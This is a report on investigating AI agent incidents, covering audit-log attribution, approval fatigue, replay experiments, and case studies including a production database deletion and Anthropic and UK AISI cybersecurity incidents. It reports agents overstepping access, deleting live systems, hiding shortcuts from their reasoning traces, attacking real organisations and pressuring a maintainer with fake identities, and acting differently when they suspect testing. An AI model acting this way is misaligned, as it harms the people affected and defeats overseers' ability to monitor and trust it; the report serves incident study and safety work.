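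A delegated token identifies both a person and the software acting for them. OAuth, a widely used standard for giving software limited access, supports this through an extension called token exchange, which puts each identity in a separate field of the token. The system that receives the token still has to log both fields, and engineers should test that it does.

Cloud logs may contain clues about whether a person or an agent acted, even if the company has set up none of this. Amazon's CloudTrail, for example, records the session name and a description of the software that made each call. But an agent that runs the ordinary command-line program may leave the same description as a person running it. Some programming agents also add a line naming themselves as co-author to each commit, or saved set of code changes. Users can remove the line or turn it off, so its absence doesn't show that a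 person wrote the code.

After an incident with a shared account, reviewers have to match the agent's activity log to the audit log. If the agent issued a delete command and the same command reached the cloud a second later, from the same computer, the agent almost certainly sent it. The reviewers should first check how far apart the two systems' clocks are, since a difference of a few seconds could lead them to match the wrong entries. Without this matching, anyone who later compiles statistics from the audit log will probably count the deletion as a human error.

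### The agent's own account

Somebody will ask the agent why it deleted the environment, and it may give a clear and contrite explanation. A language model generates that explanation as it does any other text, by continuing the conversation plausibly, and it has no dependable record of the computation that led to the command. In a new session it may not even have the log, and a leading question such as "Did you misread the runbook?" could easily get a yes. Reviewers can still use the reply to find leads. If it mentions a sentence in the runbook, they can look for that sentence in the saved copy.

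A reasoning trace is better evidence than an account written after the incident, because the model wrote it before acting. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent whose trace contained its plan to cheat on a test by skipping the checks. They also warn that written reasoning doesn't always match what produced the action.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways to score well without doing the task properly) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. During the run, the share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

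*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more detail from Google's safety report. Terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of cheating in its solutions increased by 26%. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. The penalty therefore seems to have taught the model to stop writing about shortcuts but not to stop taking them.

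This was a small run that Google didn't use for any production model, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a deployed agent's trace leaves something out. But even at the start of the run, the model didn't mention about one shortcut in nine, and at the end it still mentioned nearly two-thirds of them. A bad plan in a trace is useful evidence that the agent had one, but the absence of a bad plan is much weaker evidence that it didn't.

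Traces may become less complete as models change. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it work outside the usual step-by-step reasoning. Anything a model works out this way may never appear in its trace.

Google requires its agents to log the signals they used, the hypotheses they considered, their reasons for choosing an action and their level of confidence. Reviewers can check the signals against monitoring data and the resulting commands against the audit log, but they have no similar check for the reasons or the confidence, which are model-generated text.

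### A timeline for the billing example

Human operators' actions during an incident are often harder to reconstruct than an AI agent's. Papapanagiotou and colleagues found that records of engineers' actions were scattered across chat messages, incident notes and command lines, and that assembling them by hand was slow and often left gaps. Google now uses an AI system to build incident timelines. This is reasonable for a first draft, but someone should check each entry against its source, since the system could fill a gap with a plausible guess.

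Each entry in a timeline should be marked "logged" if a system recorded the event at the time, "remembered" if a person described it afterwards, or "inferred" if the reviewers worked it out from other evidence. For the billing example, the timeline might look like this, with invented times.

| Time | Event | Mark | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:10–14:05 | The engineer approves 40 requests from the agent | Logged | Activity log |
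| 14:08 | The billing job gets stuck | Logged | Job scheduler |
| 14:11 | The engineer asks the agent to clear the job | Logged | Activity log |
| 14:13 | The agent opens the runbook, which omits the location of the backups | Logged | Activity log; saved copy of the runbook |
| 14:16:20 | The agent proposes to recreate the environment, and the approval prompt appears | Logged | Activity log |
| 14:16:20 | The prompt displays a one-line summary without the full command | Inferred | Same request displayed again in the same software version |
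| 14:16:26 | The engineer approves | Logged | Activity log |
| 14:16:26 | The engineer doesn't know that the role can delete live systems | Remembered | Interview |
| 14:16:27 | The engineer's account deletes the environment and its backups | Logged | Cloud audit log |
| 14:16:27 | The agent, using that account, sent the command | Inferred | Matching entries in the activity log and audit log |
| 14:17 | Billing goes down | Logged | Monitoring system |
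| 14:25 | The engineer realises that the backups are gone | Remembered | Interview |
| 19:17 | Billing is running again | Logged | Monitoring system |

The marks keep the reviewers from treating a good guess as a record. If the engineer remembers a longer message than the one the reviewers reproduced, the reviewers should keep both versions until someone finds out why they differ. The software may have updated itself since the incident, for example.

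The timeline does not record why the agent chose to recreate the whole environment. The only direct source would be the agent's own text, so the reviewers should leave the reason out until they have tested it.

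## Judging the human approval

In the billing example, the engineer approved the agent's request after six seconds, but the timeline doesn't show whether that was careless. An approval is a real check only if the approver could have recognised a harmful request and stopped it. If the engineer couldn't have done that, a more careful engineer would probably have approved the request too, and billing would still have gone down.

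### What the approver saw, knew and could refuse

Reviewers should start with what the approver saw on the screen. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. Some ask only whether to allow "this action", without saying what the action is. Products offer fuller displays, such as a before-and-after comparison, mainly for file edits. A command can need more explanation than an edit, because the same command may delete a test system or a live one depending on settings that the prompt doesn't show.

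*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of agents misusing files. The user's review was a factor in 105 of them. Of these, 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved prompts that didn't show the command's effect; some involved both. People choose which mishaps to report publicly, so these proportions may not hold elsewhere.

The approver's knowledge matters as much as the display. The billing engineer didn't know about the delete rights or where the backups were. Reviewers should ask whether anyone had told the engineer either fact, because almost any fact looks easy to find in hindsight.

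Investigators should also estimate how long a proper check would have taken. Six seconds is enough to read one line. Opening the full command, looking up the role's permissions and asking the infrastructure team about the backups might take 20 minutes. Doing that for all 41 requests would take almost 14 hours, so the engineer needed some sign that this request was different.

Finally, could the engineer have refused? In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, one interviewee had refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent still respected the limit. Someone with that experience might reasonably conclude that refusing achieves little. In the billing example, a refusal would have worked, but the job would have stayed stuck.

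### Hindsight bias and the substitution test

Just-culture reviewers often apply a substitution test by considering whether a competent peer with the same information, under the same conditions, would have done the same thing. If they ask the engineer's colleagues at the review meeting, hindsight may bias the answers because the colleagues already know what happened.

Hindsight bias is the tendency, after learning an outcome, to see it as more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in the 1970s that this happens even when people try to ignore what they know. "Recreate the environment" sounds alarming to someone who has just spent a week investigating the outage, even though it sounds like routine maintenance to someone clearing a stuck job.

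*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) gives an example of a good decision that ends badly. An alarm goes off, but the person's own observation strongly suggests that nothing is wrong. Given both, the chance that the alarm is right is 8%. With the payoffs in the example, ignoring the alarm has an expected value of 7.6 and acting on it has one of −8.4. The person ignores the alarm, it turns out to be right, and the loss is 20. Ignoring it was still the better choice, but a reviewer who sees only the loss could easily call it negligent.

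Peers who don't know the outcome can judge the approval more fairly. Anthropic has described an experiment that a company could copy on a small scale. A research vendor asked 1,053 paid testers to work in a coding environment and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured.

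For an incident review, the procedure could be:

1. Recruit engineers who do similar work and haven't heard about the incident. In a small company, this may mean hiring contractors.
2. Reproduce the saved prompt in a test environment where approving it does nothing.
3. Mix it with harmless requests from the real activity log. For the billing example, 40 of these should come first.
4. Tell participants that they are helping to evaluate how people use the agent, but not which request matters. Keep individual results from their managers, and explain the purpose afterwards.
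5. Record each decision and how long it took, then ask what the participant expected the request to do.
6. Show another group the same sequence with a prompt that states what the command will delete. The difference between the groups is an estimate of how much the display contributed.

Suppose nine of ten peers approve the original prompt. With so few people, the true approval rate could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%, but even at 55% the engineer's choice would be ordinary. If five approve, the reviewers can conclude very little. If only one approves, they should find out what was different about the engineer or that day.

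The substitution test shows what peers would normally do, which may not be acceptable. If every peer approves a dangerous request, the company has a wider problem that correcting one engineer won't solve. Experienced users may not be stricter than new ones. According to a summary that CFA UK posted of an Anthropic study, new Claude Code users approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they may have been supervising it differently rather than less.

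### How often people miss dangerous requests

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough independent checking. Automation complacency is failing to monitor a machine closely because it usually works. Parasuraman and Manzey's research review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention, as they do for most engineers who supervise an agent. Both problems affected experts as well as beginners, and training did not prevent automation bias. The review predates today's agents, but its findings are a good reason to doubt that retraining the approver will fix much.

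Claude Code users approve nearly every request. Anthropic put the rate at 93% in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and at 97% in August 2026. The rate alone doesn't show whether users read the requests before approving them, because even a perfect checker would approve almost all of them if almost all were harmless. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they do push back on some things. But they can reject a plan for reasons that have little to do with danger, such as preferring a different design.

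The experiment with planted commands is better evidence. The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The billing engineer was on the 41st approval of the day.

Anthropic published these results to promote auto mode. The testers also weren't protecting their own systems, so engineers might be more careful at work. The drop during sessions is harder to dismiss, because the testers had just as little at stake at the start. The drop could still overstate fatigue if the testers who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest.

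Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Yan's figures imply that people who approved each action separately let through about 40% of those seven.

Another group set rules in advance for categories such as spending money and deleting things, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They mostly chose "ask". They saw fewer prompts, about 11 instead of 18, yet let through about 60% of the unrequested actions. A person had approved 133 of the 148 that ran. Reducing the number of prompts therefore doesn't guarantee better decisions, and fatigue can't be the only reason people approve too much. Some participants may have been happy with an action they hadn't requested, so some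 of these approvals may not have been mistakes.

People sometimes trust machines too little. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports two laboratory experiments in which participants classified items with a machine's help. Participants who were poor at the task relied too little on a machine that was much better at it. But they could weigh the machine's answer against their own evidence, while someone approving an agent's action from a one-line prompt may have none.

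### Predicting the misses

A company can estimate how many destructive requests will get past its approvers by multiplying the number of requests by the share that are destructive and the share of those that approvers miss. If one request in 400 is destructive, 20,000 requests contain 50 destructive ones.

| Approver | Share of destructive requests missed | Destructive requests approved |
|---|---|---|
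| Careful | 40% | 20 |
| Tired | 85% | About 43 |

The miss rates are close to those in Yan's and Anthropic's experiments. The rate of one in 400 is invented, so a company should substitute its own. A team of 20 would handle 20,000 requests in about five weeks if each person matched the billing engineer's pace of 41 approvals a day.

A company that relies on approval alone can predict that some engineer will approve a destructive request, though not who or when. If every tired approver were careful, about half as many destructive commands would get through, but that would still leave 20. If the agent weren't allowed to delete live systems, most of those commands would fail no matter who approved them.

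### The moral crumple zone

If a company designs a system in which some misses are inevitable and then blames whoever was on duty, it is using that person as a moral crumple zone. Madeleine Elish argues that while a car's crumple zone protects people, the human operator of an automated system ends up protecting the technology, because blaming the operator preserves confidence in the machine.

One of Elish's cases is the 2009 crash of Air France 447. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions for which they had little training. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) similarly argue that designers often keep a person in the system to handle unexpected events that the person may be unable to handle.

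The crumple zone metaphor can seem to fit almost anyone who makes a mistake near a machine, and it doesn't distinguish an operator who had no chance to prevent the incident from one who wasn't paying attention. Blame also doesn't always fall on the human. Carro and Lagnado's participants gave the AI the larger causal role when it had chosen the harmful method itself. It is best to treat the term as a warning about who may be blamed, and to use the substitution test to find out whether the blame is deserved.

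### Measuring the human contribution

Douer and Meyer also propose a way to measure how much a person contributes to decisions made with a machine:

Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Here Y is the machine's recommendation and Z is the action that follows. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, calculated as −Σ p log₂ p over the possible outcomes. Entropy is 0 when the outcome is certain and 1 bit for a choice between two equally likely options. H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty about the action that remains once one knows the recommendation. The ratio is therefore the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from the person.

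Suppose an agent reviews a company's old environments and recommends deleting half and keeping half. A person makes the final decision and is equally likely to overrule either recommendation.

| How often the person follows the agent | H(Z), in bits | Uncertainty left after the recommendation, in bits | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 97% of the time | 1 | 0.19 | 19% |
| 90% of the time | 1 | 0.47 | 47% |
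| 50% of the time | 1 | 1 | 100% |

In the second row, for example, the remaining uncertainty is −0.97 log₂ 0.97 − 0.03 log₂ 0.03, or 0.19 bits. Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a simulated weapon system in which the person had the final say. They found that the human share still fell below 20% when the machine was more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from other objects.

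The measure shows how independent the person is, but not how good their decisions are. Someone who tossed a coin would score 100%. It also works poorly for approval prompts, because an agent that asks for permission always recommends "yes". If the recommendation Y never varies, knowing it removes no uncertainty, so the human share is 100% for anyone who ever refuses and undefined for anyone who never does. A company could use the measure only where its agent sometimes recommends against an action. Even then, the formula requires behaviour to be stable over time, and fatigue changes behaviour.

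Douer and Meyer (2023) explain that this average can't be calculated for a single past event, which is usually what an incident review has. For single events, they score how reasonable the chosen action was as e^U(chosen) / e^U(best), where U is the expected payoff given what the person knew at the time. In their example, ignoring the alarm scores 1, the maximum.

Asking what the person knew is sensible, but the score depends on whether reviewers count losses in dollars or thousands of dollars. An option one unit worse than the best scores 0.37, and an option ten units worse scores almost 0. Reviewers would do better to write down the probabilities and payoffs they assumed and leave out the score.

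### The DataTalks.Club deletion

On 26 February 2026, while using Claude Code, Alexey Grigorev lost the live database of DataTalks.Club, which runs free data and machine learning courses. He describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*.

Grigorev was using Terraform, a tool that builds and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps a "state file" listing what it manages. He was adding a new website to the set-up that already ran the course platform. The agent advised him to keep the two separate, but he wanted to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

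Grigorev had recently changed computers and had left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform behaved as if nothing existed and began building duplicates. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev recalls that the agent was going to create about a hundred resources when he expected five or six. He stopped it and told it to delete only the duplicates.

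While the agent worked, Grigorev copied an archive containing the old state file to the new computer and pointed the agent to it. He didn't notice that the agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live platform. The agent then proposed "terraform destroy", a command that deletes everything listed in the state file, as "cleaner and simpler" than removing items individually. Grigorev thought this was logical and let the command run.

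The command deleted the network, the servers and a database holding two and a half years of students' work. The automatic backups disappeared too. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

It isn't clear whether Grigorev ever clicked "approve". He told Rootly that he was running the agent in a mode that skips permission prompts, and that he "saw it and didn't stop it". In his own post he wrote that the agent announced what it would do, but in the interview he said it asked him first. Both accounts come from memory, and a reviewer would need the session log to tell which is right. If he is right about the mode, he had given the agent standing permission, and he consented to this action by watching and not intervening.

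Grigorev saw the agent's reason for the command but apparently no list of what it would delete. Terraform can produce such a list, and it would have included the live database. He believed the state file covered only the duplicates. If it had, destroying everything in it would have been right. He could have refused, since he had already stopped the agent once that evening. A competent peer with the same mistaken belief might well have let the command run.

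Grigorev's earlier decisions are harder to defend. He mixed the new site with live infrastructure against the agent's advice, turned off the prompts and never fully tested restoring from the backups. He teaches Terraform, and he told Rootly that, working by hand, he would never have unpacked the live state file into that folder and then run the command. Because the agent did the unpacking, he didn't know the live state file was there, which he needed to know to judge the agent's next step.

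Grigorev wrote that the incident was his fault. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, gives the root cause as a set-up mistake on a new laptop. The AI Incident Database lists Anthropic as the developer and Grigorev as the deployer. After the incident, Grigorev began running Terraform commands himself. He also turned on deletion protection, moved the state file to shared storage and created backups that Terraform can't delete. The last three changes would help even if he were just as inattentive next time.

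### When the approver was careless

Approvers accepted a duty to check, and some of them didn't bother, so an incident review should be able to find an approver careless. Carelessness matters because careful approval is a useful safeguard. Some of Anthropic's testers did catch the dangerous command, and Anthropic concedes that its automated check, which missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, may be worse than a person who reviews every action carefully.

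Suppose the billing prompt had read "Delete the live billing system and all its backups" and eight of ten peers had refused it. If the engineer approved it in six seconds without reading it, the reviewers should record the approval as the engineer's error. They would still need to ask whether it was a single lapse or a habit, and whether the engineer knew the danger and ignored it.

But agreeing to check doesn't give anyone the means to do it. A lifeguard fails in a duty by looking at a phone instead of the pool, but not by missing a swimmer because the pool's lights are broken. The engineer in the example is closer to the second case.

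The engineer could reasonably be expected to refuse unclear requests if they were rare. But with 41 one-line summaries arriving each day, doing so could mean refusing much of the work, which few managers would welcome. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving, rather than growing trust in the agent.

Approvers who realise that they can't judge the requests should tell the manager in charge of the agent. An approver who says nothing for months shares some responsibility for what follows. Once the approver has spoken up, most of that responsibility passes to the manager.

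## Testing what the AI agent contributed

In the billing example, nobody yet knows why the agent proposed rebuilding a whole environment when it was asked to clear one stuck job. The agent's own explanation would be unreliable, but reviewers can put it back in the same position many times, which they can't do with a person, and count how often it makes each choice. First they need some ideas about what might have caused the proposal.

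### Three types of causal factor

Ezell and colleagues offer a list of candidates, modelled on the methods that aviation investigators use for human error. They sort the causes of agent incidents into three types:

- System factors are features of the agent that stay the same wherever people use it. They include its training data and feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding.
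- Contextual factors are features of the task and its setting, such as vague instructions, excessive access to tools or missing information.
- Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts.

System and contextual factors lead to a cognitive error, which comes just before the harm. A finding that stops at "the agent misjudged the risk" therefore leaves out the factors the company could change.

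| Type | Possible factor in the billing example | How reviewers could test it |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training that favours finishing a task over making the smallest change | Run a different model |
| System | A system prompt that doesn't tell the agent to prefer small repairs | Add the instruction |
| Contextual | A runbook that omits the location of the backups | Add the missing sentence |
| Contextual | A request that sets no limit on what the agent may change | Add a limit |
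| Contextual | Delete rights in the engineer's role | Remove them |
| Cognitive | Assuming that the backups were safe somewhere else | Look for the assumption in the reasoning trace |
| Cognitive | Choosing an action far larger than the task | Compare the command with the request |

The one-line summary is also a system factor, because the scaffolding displayed it, but it affected the engineer's decision rather than the agent's. The agent carried out the action without error, since the command did what it was supposed to do.

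These types are useful for finding candidate factors but less useful for deciding who should fix them. For example, a system prompt counts as a system factor whether the vendor or the customer's own team wrote it. Ezell and colleagues concede that system and contextual factors can be hard to separate, and advise putting each factor in the category that best helps someone find a remedy.

System factors are the hardest for a customer to examine, and even developers struggle with them. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI concluded that a combination of changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have caused the problem. A customer can't inspect a vendor's training, but it can test whether a different model makes the same choice.

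### How a replay works

In a replay, reviewers run an agent again from the recorded starting point, many times, with one condition changed. For the billing example, they might proceed as follows:

1. Restore the recorded state in a safe copy, with the same model version, settings, system prompt, memory and runbook. Start at 14:11, when the engineer made the request, so that the agent still has to make its choice. The copy must have no route to live systems, so recorded or simulated results stand in for the effects of any command.
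2. Decide in advance what to count. Here it is a request to delete or recreate the environment. Stop each run at that request, because whether a person would approve it is a separate question.
3. Run the agent 60 times with nothing changed, starting from a fresh copy each time.
4. Add one sentence to the runbook saying that the backups are in the same environment, and run the agent another 60 times.
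5. Have someone who doesn't know which version of the runbook each run used count the requests, and compare the rates.

Suppose the agent proposes deletion in 24 of the 60 unchanged runs, or 40%, and in 3 of the 60 runs with the extra sentence, or 5%. The difference is 35 percentage points. Chance affects both rates, so the reviewers should also calculate a 95% interval:

standard error = √(0.40 × 0.60 / 60 + 0.05 × 0.95 / 60) ≈ 0.069

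95% interval = 0.35 ± 1.96 × 0.069 ≈ 0.21 to 0.49

The extra sentence therefore reduces the rate by between about 21 and 49 points. This range is wide, but all of it is well above zero, so the missing sentence almost certainly mattered. With only 10 runs of each kind, results of four and one would give a similar difference of 30 points, but the interval would run from about −6 to 66, and the reviewers couldn't rule out that the sentence made no difference.

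The agent repeated the deletion in 40% of the unchanged runs, so the original deletion was neither a fluke nor inevitable. Reviewers who reran the agent only once would have a 60% chance of seeing nothing go wrong, and might conclude that the agent was fine.

The replay doesn't show that the runbook alone was at fault. A more cautious agent might have looked for the backups before proposing to delete anything. To test that, the reviewers could give the original runbook to another model, or to a few engineers who haven't heard about the incident.

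### Why 87.5% is not a share of blame

Reviewers may want to turn the two rates into a single figure. The usual one is the attributable fraction, the proportion of cases that would disappear if the condition changed:

(0.40 − 0.05) / 0.40 = 0.875

The extra sentence would have prevented 87.5% of the deletion proposals the agent makes with the original runbook. With so few runs, the true figure could be from about 61% to 96%.

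Attributable fractions for different conditions don't have to add up to 100%, so the runbook's 87.5% doesn't mean that only 12.5% of the blame is left for everyone else. If the company had removed the delete rights, every one of these commands would have failed, so the delete rights have an attributable fraction of 100%. The two figures add up to 187.5%. When an incident needs several conditions at once, changing any one of them would prevent it, and each condition's fraction counts all the cases that changing it would have prevented.

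Suppose also that a different model, using the original runbook, proposed deletion in 3 of 60 runs. The attributable fraction for changing the model would then also be 87.5%. The vendor could cite the first result and the runbook's author could cite the second, and both figures would be correct.

The chance that the missing sentence caused this particular deletion may differ from 87.5%. It equals 87.5% only if adding the sentence never leads the agent to propose a deletion it would otherwise have avoided. That condition seems likely to hold here, but comparing rates can't prove it. Blame also depends on what people knew and what their duties were, which a replay doesn't measure.

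### How Anthropic changed its explanation

Anthropic has published unusually detailed replays of real incidents, and it changed its explanation of them after running the replays. Nobody approved the agents' individual actions in these incidents, so they are evidence about agents, not approvers.

Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July 2026. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's network. The models were told in the prompt that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the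 exercises.

Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". "Harness" means scaffolding, and an alignment failure is a model not behaving as its developer intends. Anthropic argued that the models had treated real systems as part of the exercise because they took the statements in the prompt as true. Citing blameless practice, it said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

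It also criticised how far one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, had gone, and reported that the older Claude Opus 4.7 had continued after recognising that its target was real. But it described the behaviour of the newest of the three, an unreleased research model, as somewhat reassuring, because that model had stopped on its own when it realised the same thing.

Six weeks later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added two failures in the models themselves. One was biased reasoning, which meant interpreting evidence selectively to justify continuing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about its models' beliefs based on what the models said they believed.

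It had also found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so didn't work. The model tried to give up seven more times, and along the way broke into someone else's system. In Ezell and colleagues' terms, the broken command was a contextual factor.

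For the three original incidents, Anthropic edited the recorded transcripts and reran the models from the edited points.

| Model | Change to the record | What Anthropic counted | Without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the system was real | Actions outside the test environment | About 45% | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the task's limits, just before the action | Runs that stopped | 0% | 90% |
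| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three turns earlier | Runs that stopped | 0% | 40% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was an established business | Actions against the target | 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the target's system that access was not permitted | Actions against the target | 69% | 23%, nearly all of them only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | Actions against the target | 69% | 0% |
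| Research model | Details of the real company made to look fictional | Runs that stopped within ten actions | 5.5% | 0% |
| Research model | A statement, inserted into its reasoning, that the target was real | Runs that stopped within ten actions | 5.5% | 100% |

The Mythos 5 results undermine the July explanation. If the model had acted because it believed the system was simulated, signs that the system was real should have made it act less often. With those signs, the share of runs in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but its actions hardly changed. When Anthropic added a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet, the model stopped using its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

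Anthropic also showed each piece of evidence from the incident separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged that 79% of the evidence came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so alongside only 1% of its actions. It could evidently recognise the signs, but it seldom did so during the task.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, already knew that its target was a real company but assumed that the company had agreed to take part. Information about permission changed its behaviour, unlike information about whether the target was real, so a clear statement of what was off limits might well have prevented that incident. A reviewer who tested only whether the model knew the target was real would have missed this.

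The research model's decision to stop, which had reassured Anthropic in July, turned out to be unusual. In replays from the same point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each further ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, about half of the runs would have stopped within 120 actions. But Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and the model could have continued for much longer. When its instructions let it end a broken task without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of losing its original target.

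Anthropic found that inserting a neutral statement into the research model's reasoning raised the rate of stopping from 5.5% to 14%, so some of the effect of an edit in a replay may come from adding any text at all. In the billing example, the reviewers could check this with a third set of 60 runs, with an irrelevant sentence about invoice formats added to the runbook. They should also put the sentence about backups in the runbook, where the agent would normally read it. The same sentence placed just before the agent's decision could have a much larger effect, as the reminders to Mythos 5 did.

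Anthropic also looked for system factors in its training and found no single root cause of the biased reasoning. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early versions of exercises that reward a model for accepting failure when something legitimately blocks its task. It released the version without the exercises, partly because its employees found it more usable, and is now reasonably confident that leaving them out was a mistake. In a test that no customer could have run, a comparison model trained with a broader set of these exercises averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5.

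The July account was right about internet access. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been sealed, which would give the open connection an attributable fraction of 100%. But closing the connection wouldn't change what the models do when somebody deliberately gives them internet access, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had done with Mythos 5 in the same month.

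### The UK AI Security Institute's replays

On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 of these runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, so this was strictly a near miss, though AISI calls it an incident.

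AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the vendors' misuse filters. It also listed the agent's persistence, the lack of live monitoring, and the lack of an instruction against social engineering (manipulating people to gain access) as contributing factors. In some runs, an error in the prompt had made the challenge appear unsolvable within the rules. But AISI found the same behaviour in some runs with correct instructions, so the error can't fully explain it.

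Each run of a replay should start from a clean copy so that earlier runs can't affect it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or 21%. These repeated runs resemble a replay, but they weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. One bad run may therefore have made others more likely.

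In October, AISI published proper replays in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). During a long task, an agent periodically writes a summary of its work so far and continues from that. The researchers edited the summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code, adding up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. A simulator supplied the results of the agent's commands, so nothing reached the outside world. They ran each model 25 times with each even number of added statements from 0 to 16, for a total of 225 runs per model.

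Mythos 5 continued in every run, even with all 16 statements. When Järviniemi and colleagues separately asked it about the situation, about four statements were enough that most of its answers described continuing as harmful to a real person and outside the task. They then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model continued in only 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%, but the explicit instruction clearly had a large effect.

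Anthropic's replays show much the same pattern, with a direct instruction having a large effect and evidence of harm having little. The two organisations shared transcripts and discussed their findings, so Anthropic's results are not fully independent confirmation. However, a single blunt line about a live host was enough to end Mythos 5's original approach in Anthropic's test, while 16 statements had no visible effect in AISI's. This may be because Anthropic's line appeared in the latest output the model had read, while AISI's statements were in a longer summary. Järviniemi and colleagues also counted preparing for an attack as continuing.

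Most of the other models that AISI tested showed the same gap between answers and actions, though to a lesser extent. In the billing example, reviewers would therefore learn little by asking the agent whether it would delete a live system without checking the backups, because it would probably say no. They have to give it the task and see what it does.

### Where replay falls short

To replay a decision, reviewers need the model that was running at the time, but vendors retire old versions. Testing a successor can give a very different result. When Anthropic replayed one decision from the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 held back on its next turn about 23% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 held back every time. But at a decision point in the research model's incident, Opus 5 almost never held back. Reviewers can't assume that a newer model is safer in their case, or that they can learn anything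 about the old model from its behaviour.

Models may also notice that they are being tested. In AISI's wider evaluation of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%. Some of this decline may be real improvement, but Järviniemi and colleagues don't credit all of it to better training, because Anthropic's newer models were much more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested.

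Recognising a simulation could also make a model take more risks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it attempted delivery in 32%. It may have been less careful because it thought nothing was at stake. AISI left it out of the main analysis of the July incident for this reason. In a replay of the billing incident, an agent might notice that the supposedly live system has no customers. The reviewers can fill the copy with realistic traffic and search the reasoning traces for signs of suspicion, though an agent's suspicion may not appear in its trace.

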